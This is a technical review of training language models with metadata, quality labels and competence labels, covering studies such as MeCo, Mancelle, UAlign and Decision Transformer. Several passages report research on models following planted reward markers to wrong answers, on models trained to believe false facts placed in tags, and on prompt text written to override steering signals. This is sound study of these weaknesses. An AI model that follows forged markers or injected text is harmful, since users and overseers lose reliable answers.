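Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* to separate good text from bad. They scored segments of the training text for problems such as toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" tag before each segment. Without tags, a model trained on the same text learns a mixture:

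P(text) = P(good) · P(text | good) + P(bad) · P(text | bad)

If a fifth of the training text is bad, a model trained without tags will write bad text roughly a fifth of the time. With tags, the model learns good and bad text separately, and a developer can ask for good text by starting the prompt with "good". Deleting the bad text would be simpler, but it would also remove any useful information in it. For example, a rude forum post might be the only training text that says Glasgow was European City of Culture.

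Castillo and colleagues report that the tags reduced undesirable output, even when prompts were designed to provoke it, and that the model kept its performance on other tasks.

Copying this recipe exactly would be a mistake with competence labels. A model trained on tagged text learns to write bad text after the "bad" tag, which does no harm as long as nobody uses that tag. But a quiz assistant will regularly receive the label UNKNOWN. If its training examples paired UNKNOWN with its own wrong answers, it would learn to give wrong answers after that label. The examples therefore have to pair UNKNOWN with the reply the developers want, such as "I don't know".

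### Source addresses and the cooldown

Metadata can also help a model learn, even if nobody supplies it after training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They added metadata during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They point out that web pages about Apple's Tim Cook range from biographies to jokes about his surname. The text of a page is easier to predict when the model is also given the page's source.

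Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, the address of the website precedes each document. The model learns to predict the document but not the address.
2. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the documents come without addresses.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. Results varied by test, from a gain of 5.2 points on one set of science questions to a loss of 1.6 points on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found improvements at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

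Without the cooldown, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, 5.4 points below the ordinary model. Mixing the documents without addresses evenly into training, instead of saving them for the end, worked nearly as well as the cooldown (56.4%). So a model can come to depend on a label that is always present, and a small share of unlabelled examples is enough to prevent this.

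The MeCo model still responded to addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as a quiz site for science questions, which raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's by only 0.1 points. In a separate test without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model got 54.7% of commonsense questions right with no address, 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With the 4chan address, it also did 2.9 points worse on easy science questions.

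The address contains no information about the answer, so the model must have been imitating the kind of text it associated with each site. A competence label could cause the same problem if the model learns to give a poor answer after UNKNOWN.

During training, the meaning of the addresses hardly mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%, and only the last part of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. The benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together. It is unclear whether this helps the model give more weight to useful sources or organise what it reads. This fits Jia and Wu's finding that a made-up word worked as well as "Reward" in their answer markers. The wording of a competence label may also matter little after enough training, although it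 clearly matters for models without such training.

### What a model may not learn to infer

Training does not push a model to infer information that it always receives. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with artificial languages, where they knew exactly what the metadata revealed.

Each text in the experiment starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished text is between 32 and 243 symbols long. Each round has two rulebooks, and the program picks one at random for each text, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata names the rulebooks used in the first round, the first three rounds or all five. Half of the training texts came with this metadata, and the other half had blank placeholders instead. Another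 model was trained only on texts with placeholders.

Higuchi and colleagues then tested the models without metadata and measured three things:

- **Prediction of the next symbol.** All models did about equally well. Those trained with metadata did much better only when they also received it in the test.
- **Knowledge of the grammar.** Probes tried to read from the models' internal states which rulebooks had produced a text. After five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five rounds of metadata did no better than chance, while probes on the model trained without metadata did considerably better. The gap had largely disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols.
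- **Grammatical accuracy.** The models received the beginning of a text and completed it, and a program checked whether the whole text followed the rules.

The table shows the percentage of completed texts that were grammatical.

| Rounds named in training metadata | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
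| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

When the model saw only five symbols, training with detailed metadata made its results much worse. When it saw longer beginnings, training with metadata about one or three rounds improved results by a few points, but naming all five rounds brought almost no benefit at any length.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. Let m stand for the metadata. A model that doesn't receive it has to consider every possibility:

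P(continuation | beginning) = Σ_m P(continuation | beginning, m) · P(m | beginning)

Training with metadata makes the first factor easier to learn, because the metadata identifies the grammar each text follows. But it trains the model less on the second factor, inferring the grammar from the text. This weakness matters only when the model is given a short beginning of a text, because a long one makes the grammar easy to infer.

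One of their results is hard to reconcile with this account. A model that can't infer the grammar from five symbols should also be worse at predicting the sixth, yet the loss on that prediction was practically the same for all models (0.887). Whatever the reason, the training loss did not indicate that some models would fail completely at writing texts from short beginnings.

Higuchi and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' ten tests put five worked examples before each question, so the prompts were long enough to show what kind of text was needed. They also ended training with a cooldown, which might have restored some of the lost ability, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed text with and without metadata throughout training.

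For competence labels, the same formula becomes

P(reply | question) = P(reply | question, KNOWN) · P(KNOWN | question) + P(reply | question, UNKNOWN) · P(UNKNOWN | question)

The second factor in each product is the model's own judgement of whether it knows the answer. A quiz assistant that had a label for every training question would get little practice at judging this. A longer prompt might not make up for that, because a longer question about the City of Culture doesn't necessarily show whether the assistant knows the answer, in the way that more text shows which grammar is in use.

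### Labels for quality

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used labels that describe a text's quality directly, unlike source addresses. A language model judged each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and efficiency, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Each score became one of five labels: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high. The method is inspired by reward-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act according to a stated score.

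In the main experiment on general text, the researchers took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and trained it on about 106 billion more. Only certain math and code documents, about 15% of the data, had labels. They then tested the same model with each label and without one. The table shows its scores in per cent. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

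| Label in use | Average of eight tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 |

A model trained in the ordinary way on the same text also averaged 46.8%, even though Cui and colleagues gave it whichever label worked best. The whole 6.3-point gain therefore depended on giving the model a good label when it was used. Unlike MeCo, this training didn't improve the model when no label was present. The researchers also chose the best label using the test results, so the gain on new tasks might be somewhat smaller.

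The average for "low" is almost the same as for no label because two large differences cancel out. With "low", the model scored 9.7 points worse on GSM8K, solving fewer problems than it was able to, and 9.4 points better on MBPP. Every label improved the MBPP score, and "low" improved it more than "high", so the presence of a label mattered more on this test than its content. One possible reason is that only mathematics and code documents had labels in training, so any label suggested that one of these would follow. A developer who compared KNOWN only with no label could similarly mistake the effect of having any label for the effect of KNOWN itself.

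"High" was not the best label for programming, probably because it had become associated with features other than quality. In a related experiment, only about 3.5% of documents in a collection of code had the top score, and many of those followed narrow templates. With "high", the model wrote longer programs than with "medium-low" and more often tried to load software that wasn't available. In the original version of MBPP, the "high" label also led the model to give functions more descriptive names than the test required. It used the wrong name in 58.3% of its programs, compared with 3.9% without a label, and its score fell from 49.6% to 21.8%. Cui and colleagues then changed the test to supply the name, and the table shows results from this new version.

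A competence label could have side effects in the same way. If the questions labeled KNOWN are mostly about famous people and have one-word answers, the model may also learn to keep its answers short when it sees KNOWN, and may leave out a caveat that the user needs.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues compared training on only the top-rated mathematics documents with training on lower-rated ones too. Including the lower-rated documents worked better, and using only the top group eventually lowered performance because the model saw the same few documents too often. This supports keeping imperfect data, but all the versions had quality labels, so the comparison can't show that the labels made the weaker documents useful.

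The benefit of labels also depends on whether the extra training itself helps. A larger model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1% on GSM8K. Further training on mathematics documents lowered this to 78.3% without labels and 87.5% with them. On HumanEval, however, further training on labelled code raised the score from 59.0% to 70.0%.

The judge's written comments can also serve as labels in place of single words. They raised the average in the main experiment from 53.1% to 55.7%, although the researchers searched 50 possible comments for the best one to use. A competence label could also give a reason, such as "often confuses host cities", but a predictor that outputs only a probability can't supply one.

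### Separating training from use

A model that benefits from metadata may have learned to use it in training, or may simply interpret it as part of the prompt. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) separated these effects by training models on news articles with and without metadata, then testing both kinds of model with and without it. The metadata was each article's web address, country and continent. Everything else about the training was the same.

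The test used 1,700 pairs of questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. A model passed a pair if it ranked each country's answer above the other's when the prompt named that country. Without metadata in the prompts, the two were identical, so the pass rate had to be zero.

With metadata in the prompt, models with 1 billion parameters had a pass rate of 6.0% after ordinary training and 7.8% after training with metadata. For models with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 21.4% and 24.1%. Training with metadata therefore helped, but most of the effect came from including the country in the prompt, which models could use without special training. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the gain from training grew with model size, from 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Relative to the pass rate after ordinary training, however, the gain shrank from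 29% to 13%. Each model was trained only once, so neither trend is certain.

The same design would suit competence labels. Developers would train one model with labels and one without, then give both models labels at test time. If the second model did almost as well, they could put the label in the prompt and skip training with labels. The gap between the two models could be larger than in MAPLE, because a country's name has an obvious meaning to any language model, whereas a model has to learn how much weight to give a particular predictor.

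Mukherjee and colleagues also found that metadata couldn't make up for missing knowledge. When they left a continent out of the training data, the models predicted that continent's news less well, with or without metadata. Similarly, a KNOWN label can't help a quiz assistant answer a question about Glasgow's year as City of Culture if its training data never covered the subject.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, applies metadata on a much larger scale. The model has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. A line before each training text gave its type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict this line. After that, the line stayed in the input but no longer counted towards the loss, because StepFun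 assumed that the model had learned to use it. StepFun's account of the method includes no comparison with a model trained without metadata, so it shows that the method is practical for a large model but not how much it helps.

Developers disagree about whether a model should learn to predict the metadata. Gao and colleagues found that this slightly lowered performance, while Cui and colleagues included it in pretraining. The choice could matter more for competence labels. Metadata comes before the text, so predicting it mostly teaches a model how common each kind of text is. A competence label can come after the question, and learning to predict it there would give the model practice at judging its own competence, an ability it might otherwise lose, but nobody seems to have tested this.

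### A channel that the text cannot alter

Metadata usually enters a model in the same stream as the rest of the text, which can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues designed their Mancelle models to prevent this. In their example, a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit isn't told which kind of text to write. It has to infer this from the text so far, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change what it infers. In the formula from the grammar study, whoever writes the beginning controls P(m | beginning). If the model receives m as a separate input, the formula no longer includes that factor.

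The Mancelle models have two parts. An encoder processes only the control signals, and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so words in a prompt can't change a signal that a developer has set. The larger model has 3 billion parameters and 844 possible signals, each describing a feature of the next stretch of text. A signal can mark a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified. Castillo and colleagues took the features from the internal workings of another model, Gemma 3 4B. During training, they also joined pieces of different documents, which made the text harder to predict from what came before and the signals more useful for predicting it.

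To test the design, researchers set signals for particular concepts and had attackers add text to the prompts meant to suppress those concepts. The larger Mancelle model kept most of its steering under these attacks. Two stronger open models, steered by instructions in their prompts, lost most of theirs in the same kind of test. A smaller Mancelle model also did much better than a model of similar size that had the same training data but no separate channel. The protection applies only to attacks through the text. Attacks that directly changed the model's internal state weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

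The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a comparable open model on most general tests. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating its training data nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining.

A separate channel would keep users from forging a competence label, but a user might still change the label by rephrasing the question, because the predictor that produces the label has to read it. The Mancelle models have a similar weakness because they predict the signals from the text when no developer sets them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to manipulate those predictions, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

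That side task of predicting signals could be useful in itself because it gives the model practice at inferring signals it isn't given, the ability that suffered in the grammar study. A conditioned model could likewise learn to predict its own competence label and use the prediction when the real label is missing.

Robust control also has a drawback when the signal can be wrong. Castillo and colleagues want their models to follow the signal even when the text contradicts it. A quiz assistant should sometimes follow the text instead, for example when the label reads UNKNOWN but the user has pasted an article that names Glasgow. Joining unrelated documents to increase reliance on the signal would therefore be a poor choice for competence labels. Developers can protect a label from tampering and still train the model to doubt it, but the Mancelle experiments tested only the protection against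 tampering.

### Labels that expire

Document metadata, such as the fact that an article came from Wikipedia, stays true whichever model reads the text. But a competence label describes a particular model at a particular time, so it can become false when the model changes, even if the question stays the same.

Suppose developers test a quiz assistant on 1,000 questions, and it knows the answers to 300. They label the other 700 UNKNOWN and then train the assistant on more text, from which it learns 100 of the missing answers. Now 100 of the UNKNOWN labels are wrong. If they fine-tune the assistant on the old labels, with "I don't know" as the target, they will teach it to refuse questions it has just learned to answer. A predictor trained on the old results would make the same errors on new questions about the same topics.

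Xue and colleagues found only a small shift in what their model knew after UAlign's training, but that training was meant to draw out existing knowledge. Pretraining adds new knowledge, so competence labels measured at the start would be useless long before the end. They make sense only late in training, when the model's knowledge is fairly stable, and developers have to measure them again for each new version. If they sample ten answers per question, as UAlign does, 100,000 questions require a million answers each time. By contrast, developers can record each document's source once and use it for trillions of tokens, as StepFun did, and for every later model.

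A document's quality is the same for every model, but its usefulness for training depends on the model. Cui and colleagues computed their quality labels once, and they suggest that recomputing them as the model improves might help, because distinctions that are informative early in training may become less so.

Because competence labels expire, developers would also have to test the model again just before a cooldown and write new target replies. In MeCo, removing the addresses was enough because the documents were still valid training material. A cooldown for competence labels would remove the labels but still need a target reply for each question, and an outdated "I don't know" would do as much harm then as earlier in training. If MeCo's result carries over, a model trained on the new targets would practise judging its own knowledge in the last stage of training and still respond to labels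 afterwards.

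## How far does the behaviour carry over to cases not seen in training?

The predictor turns a question into a competence label, and the conditioned model turns the question and the label into a reply. Both steps are learned, so either can fail on a case that differs from the training data. Which step is at risk depends on how the case differs.

| New case | Example for the quiz assistant | Must the predictor generalise? | Must the response to the label generalise? |
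|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chemistry, after training on trivia | Yes | Yes, though the label keeps its meaning |
| Wording of the label | "Confidence: high" instead of KNOWN | No | Yes |
| Label value or combination | 99%, when no training label exceeded 90% | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Kind of task | Writing a biography | Yes | Yes |
| Changed model | The assistant after further training | Yes | Yes, if the training altered its response |

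### New topics

Xue and colleagues tested UAlign on LSQA, a set of language-specific questions in several languages that was not used in training. UAlign gives the model two predicted estimates of its own knowledge as input. The table shows the same two measures as before, in per cent.

| | Llama-3-8B: precision | Llama-3-8B: truthfulness | Mistral-7B: precision | Mistral-7B: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
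| Prompt with examples, no training | 77.4 | 53.0 | 74.1 | 47.7 |
| Prompt with step-by-step reasoning, no training | 74.0 | 49.4 | 79.2 | 52.6 |
| R-Tuning | 71.5 | 52.2 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| RL-PPO (no labels) | 72.2 | 48.4 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| UAlign | 79.6 | 55.9 | 76.3 | 52.9 |
| UAlign without entropy | 76.1 | 54.4 | 75.3 | 50.2 |

UAlign beat every baseline on both precision and truthfulness with Llama. With Mistral, the reasoning prompt, which requires no training, had higher precision than UAlign and almost the same truthfulness.

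The comparison with RL-PPO, which trains without the labels, best isolates their effect. On familiar questions, UAlign's precision was higher by 2.0 points on Llama and 1.7 on Mistral when the averages are recalculated from the separate question sets, or by 2.7 on both using the paper's printed averages. On the unfamiliar questions in LSQA, the lead was 7.4 points on Llama and 1.8 on Mistral. The Llama gap was large mostly because RL-PPO lowered precision to 5.2 points below that of the untrained model, while UAlign raised it by 2.2. The Llama result is encouraging for labels, but it comes from one model and one question set.

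LSQA provides little evidence about abstention. The rough calculation used earlier for familiar questions suggests that UAlign refused about 4% of the unknown questions on Llama and 11% on Mistral. An error of a point or two in the published figures would change those estimates a lot. The new questions also resembled the training questions in form, since all of them had short factual answers.

The predictor may well be the weaker step on new topics. Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier, for example, did well on familiar trivia but much worse on other kinds of question. A conditioned model that responds perfectly to its labels can't correct for this, because it can't detect that the labels have become less accurate.

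### New wording

The same predictor output can be presented in new wording. Jia and Wu tested this with the Qwen3-8B model that had learned to find the correct option by following the marker "(Reward: 5)". They put markers in four other formats on wrong options. The model followed "(Quality: High)" in 80.0% of cases, a reward-model score in 86.0%, a star rating in 91.3% and "[Score: 9/10]" in 97.7%, compared with 99.3% for the original marker. Its accuracy with the new markers ranged from 2.3% to 17.7%.

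Changing only the word had a more varied effect. The model followed "points" in 96.0% of cases, the made-up "Florp" in 80.7%, "Temperature" in 54.7% and "Cost" in 23.3%. A model could be trained to follow any word, but after training on "Reward", it followed words with a similar meaning most often. Gemma-2-9B was less selective, following even "temperature" in 95.3% of cases in a separate test. Another test of Gemma used eight formats, including a confidence field, which closely resembles a competence label. In seven of the formats, accuracy was at most 11% when the markers were on wrong options.

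Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the models may have had part of the tendency before training. Still, in another test with eight formats, models trained with markers followed the markers 50 to 90 percentage points more often than models trained on unmarked questions.

A model trained to rely on one marker can also rely on another that nobody has checked. If developers replace a good predictor with a poor one and rename the label, the model may rely on the new label as heavily as on the old one. This also weakens the case for using reserved tokens to protect against forgery. A user who can't produce the reserved token for KNOWN might get much the same effect by typing "Confidence: high". Developers would need to include such imitations in the training data and train the model to ignore them.

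### Values outside the training range

A developer might hope to improve a model's answers by giving it a higher label than any it saw in training. Researchers have studied this idea closely in return-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the label is a score for how well an attempt at a task turned out, not a description of what a model knows.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on recorded attempts at games and simulated movement tasks. Before each action, the model read the total reward still to come in that attempt:

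R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. After training, the researchers entered the score they wanted, let the model act, and subtracted each reward as it arrived. On one set of mixed-quality recordings of a hopping robot, this scored 82.7, where 100 is expert level, while a model that imitated all the recordings without score labels reached 27.6.

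Much of this benefit may come from picking out the good recordings. On three movement tasks with medium-quality data, imitating only the best tenth of the data scored 62.5 on average, compared with 61.4 for Decision Transformer. The transformer architecture also seems to matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small ordinary network that matched Decision Transformer on most tasks when given the same kind of label.

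Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, explain what such a model learns when it has unlimited data:

P(action | state, score) = P(action | state) · P(score | state, action) / P(score | state)

Every probability on the right-hand side of the formula describes the training data. When asked for a high score, the model more often chooses actions that preceded high scores in that data, but it gains no new actions. If a score never occurred in a given state, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. A real network still produces some output in that case, but its training doesn't determine whether that output is any good.

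Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can fall short of the requested score:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and α is the smallest share of recorded attempts, from any starting point, that reached the requested score. H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. For a single step with ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the attempts reached the score. If only one in a hundred did, the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the score can't exceed 1. In longer tasks, high scores can be so rare that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with H, even when chance plays no part.

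Later work has found the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) attributes failures to improve through practice to having few high scores in the original data. In an experiment from *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), Decision Transformer struggled to find better actions than those in its data, but methods that also used a separate estimate of each action's value could find them.

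The equivalent for the quiz assistant would be labelling every question KNOWN in the hope of better answers. The label can lead the model to give an answer that it would otherwise give only sometimes, such as "Glasgow", but not one that it never learned. If questions about medieval canals were always labelled UNKNOWN in training, labelling one KNOWN is also a new combination, although the assistant has seen both parts before. BlenderBot confidently made up answers when researchers forced its "sure" token, and this assistant might do the same.

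A stated reliability can also fall outside the range seen in training. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told a Gemma and a Qwen model which of four options a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. At 25%, the prediction gives no information because that is chance, and at 0% it rules the option out. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted option at both values, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%. Neither had been specially trained on such statements. Developers who train a model on stated reliabilities, say from 60% to 95%, should test much lower values before assuming that it has understood the scale.

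### Luck that looks like knowledge

Labels based on outcomes have a second problem, which more data of the same kind won't solve. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate it with a choice between a safe action, which always earns 1 point, and gambles. One gamble earns 1 point half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The recorded attempts use each action equally often. Among those that earned exactly 1 point, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble and won. A model asked for 1 point copies that mixture and earns on average

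(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The model could have had 1 point every time. Gambles that paid off carry the same label as the safe choices, and gambles that lost carry a different one, so the model never learns how many points it loses by gambling.

Labels from a four-option quiz can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant guesses on 1,000 questions whose answers it doesn't know. It gets about 250 right, and if developers label each question after one try, they mark all 250 KNOWN. If the assistant really can answer another 250 questions, half of its KNOWN labels come from luck. Fine-tuning on these labels teaches the assistant to answer plainly even when it doesn't know the answer.

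Asking a question repeatedly helps distinguish knowledge from guessing only if the rule for counting it as known is strict enough. UAlign's rule requires one right answer in ten, so a model guessing independently at random on four-option questions would be counted as knowing 94% of them. Requiring five right answers lowers this to 8%. But models often repeat the same guess. A model that picks the same option all ten times can still get a quarter of the questions right, scoring ten out of ten on each. Shuffling the options would expose a habit of choosing the first one, but not a consistent preference for a wrong fact.

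Paster and colleagues address this by grouping attempts in which the model behaved alike and labelling each attempt with its group's average score. Their method, ESPER, trains a network to form the groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict how chance events turned out. On three tasks where the best possible average is 1, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.00 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

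A predictor given only the question can do something similar for competence labels. It has no information about which guesses were lucky, so if it is well calibrated it will estimate about 25% for each of the 1,000 questions. That is another reason to train the conditioned model on predicted labels, provided that the predictor hasn't memorised the lucky guesses.

### New kinds of task

A label that works for one-word answers may be of little use for a biography, which can contain fifty claims that the model knows to varying degrees. Xue and colleagues say they have not tested UAlign on long answers, open-ended instructions or reasoning, partly because uncertainty is harder to estimate in those tasks.

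Researchers have studied how to produce labels about what a model knows more than how to train a model to act on them. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as how likely they were to answer a question correctly or whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. They scored the models relative to a simple rule that ignores the individual question, such as always giving the most common answer. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of prediction tasks improved the overall score of all three models they trained, as measured on source datasets not used in training.

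Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of prediction and tested it on others. Reinforcement learning often improved its predictions on the untrained kinds, but unevenly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer robustly, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Training models to predict how a judge would rate their conduct in long conversations improved two of three models on short prediction tasks and made the third worse. Kim and Moon's fine-tuned models predicted their overall accuracy on unseen visual tasks better than they identified their specific weaknesses. A predictor trained on trivia could therefore be about right on average for a new kind of task and still label the wrong cases.

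A model can carry its response to a label over to new tasks, even those where the predictor's output isn't useful. Jia and Wu gave their Qwen3 model, trained only to choose letters, math problems that required a written number, and added a line promising "5 reward" for the answer 42. The model wrote 42 in 79.5% of cases, 52 percentage points more than the control, and its accuracy fell from 29.5% to 7.5%. Unlike that line, UNKNOWN doesn't name an answer, but an assistant trained to refuse trivia questions labelled UNKNOWN might also refuse to write a biography with that label, even if it could get most of it right.

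### Trust in a source

The cases so far involve labels that are new in some respect. A model can also learn to accept any statement from a familiar source, including statements it has never seen. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train this behaviour. They put a fact, usually false, in a tag at the start of each training document, and the rest of the document was written as if the fact were true. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from.

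Qwen3-8B did this on 9% of simple questions before training, 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. The rates were lower for facts from other collections, and the model gave up these beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on a single false fact. Adding more facts seems to have helped more than adding more documents about each fact. With 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate from 28% to 32%.

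No training document contradicted its tag, so nothing in training taught the model when not to follow a tag. If competence labels work similarly, training on many topics will make the model follow labels on more topics, whether those labels are right or wrong. To teach caution across as many topics, training would need to include wrong labels as varied as the right ones.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a subtler kind of trust, which affects what a model learns later. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

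1. The model learned to answer questions about famous people under invented names. Separate definitions stated which person each name stood for, and each began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.
2. The model then trained on definitions of new names, again with both strings but without any questions.

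The model answered questions about the new names better when their definitions began with the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it grew with model size and with how reliable the strings were. When the strings were right 95% of the time in the first stage, they affected what the model absorbed in that stage more than whether a definition fitted the answers did.

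One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model learns to trust a string that has proved reliable. When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on definitions marked with a third string, which it had never seen, than on those marked with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. They also found no such effect on learning when the definitions were in the prompt with the question, as expected, since the model then has nothing to store. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of further training on labelled text, not about how a model treats a label in its prompt.

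*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the finding as the model inferring how reliable a source is from how well its statements fit the rest of the training data. But models don't always use such information. *Believe It or Not* (2025) added notices to training documents stating that their contents were false. The models could recognise the notices when asked, yet training on the documents still changed their beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that training did not penalise ignoring a notice, whereas believing the unreliable string led to wrong answers.

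Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how models handle sources of differing quality, suggests that capable models trained with document metadata could learn to judge sources, but this is a prediction.

### A model that has changed

Competence labels become outdated when further training changes what a model knows. The few available measurements suggest that how much accuracy the labels lose depends heavily on the kind of training.

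Zeng and colleagues computed most of their labels once, from the original model, and used them throughout reinforcement learning. In a comparison run, they periodically recomputed the labels from the current model, which made no significant difference to how well the training worked. They had expected this because their method makes only small changes to the model. The comparison did not measure how many of the original labels had become wrong.

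Other training changes much more of what a model knows. The chemistry model's accuracy on the test reactions rose from 31.0% to 42.8% between the first and third stages of its training, so labels measured after the first stage would have been wrong for at least 11.8% of those reactions after the third.

The net change in a model's accuracy gives only a lower limit on how many labels have become wrong, because gains and losses cancel out. If the quiz assistant learns 50 answers and forgets 50 others out of 1,000, its accuracy is unchanged but 100 labels are wrong. The small net shift that Xue and colleagues measured after UAlign's training could likewise hide larger gains and losses. Developers can detect these by testing the model on the same questions after every update and counting the answers gained and lost. Running the old model a second time would show how many of the changes are due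 to chance.

A predictor built for the previous version of a model may still rank questions fairly well after an update, since Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage when a model predicted its own behaviour instead of another model's. Its estimates are more likely to be too high or too low overall. If the model has improved, the predictor will give too many UNKNOWN labels, and recalibrating it on a small set of checked questions may be enough to correct this. A probe is riskier than a predictor that reads only text, because an update can alter the internal numbers that the probe depends on.

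An update could also weaken the model's response to its labels. Gao and colleagues' model still reacted to website addresses after 16 billion tokens of training without them, which suggests that a learned response can last. Nobody seems to have measured how long the response to competence labels lasts.

Labels can go out of date even without further training. When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched GPT-OSS-20B from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose by more than five points, so some problems that should be labelled UNKNOWN at low effort should be labelled KNOWN at high effort. A search tool or a longer time limit could have the same effect, so developers would have to measure the labels again for each setting.
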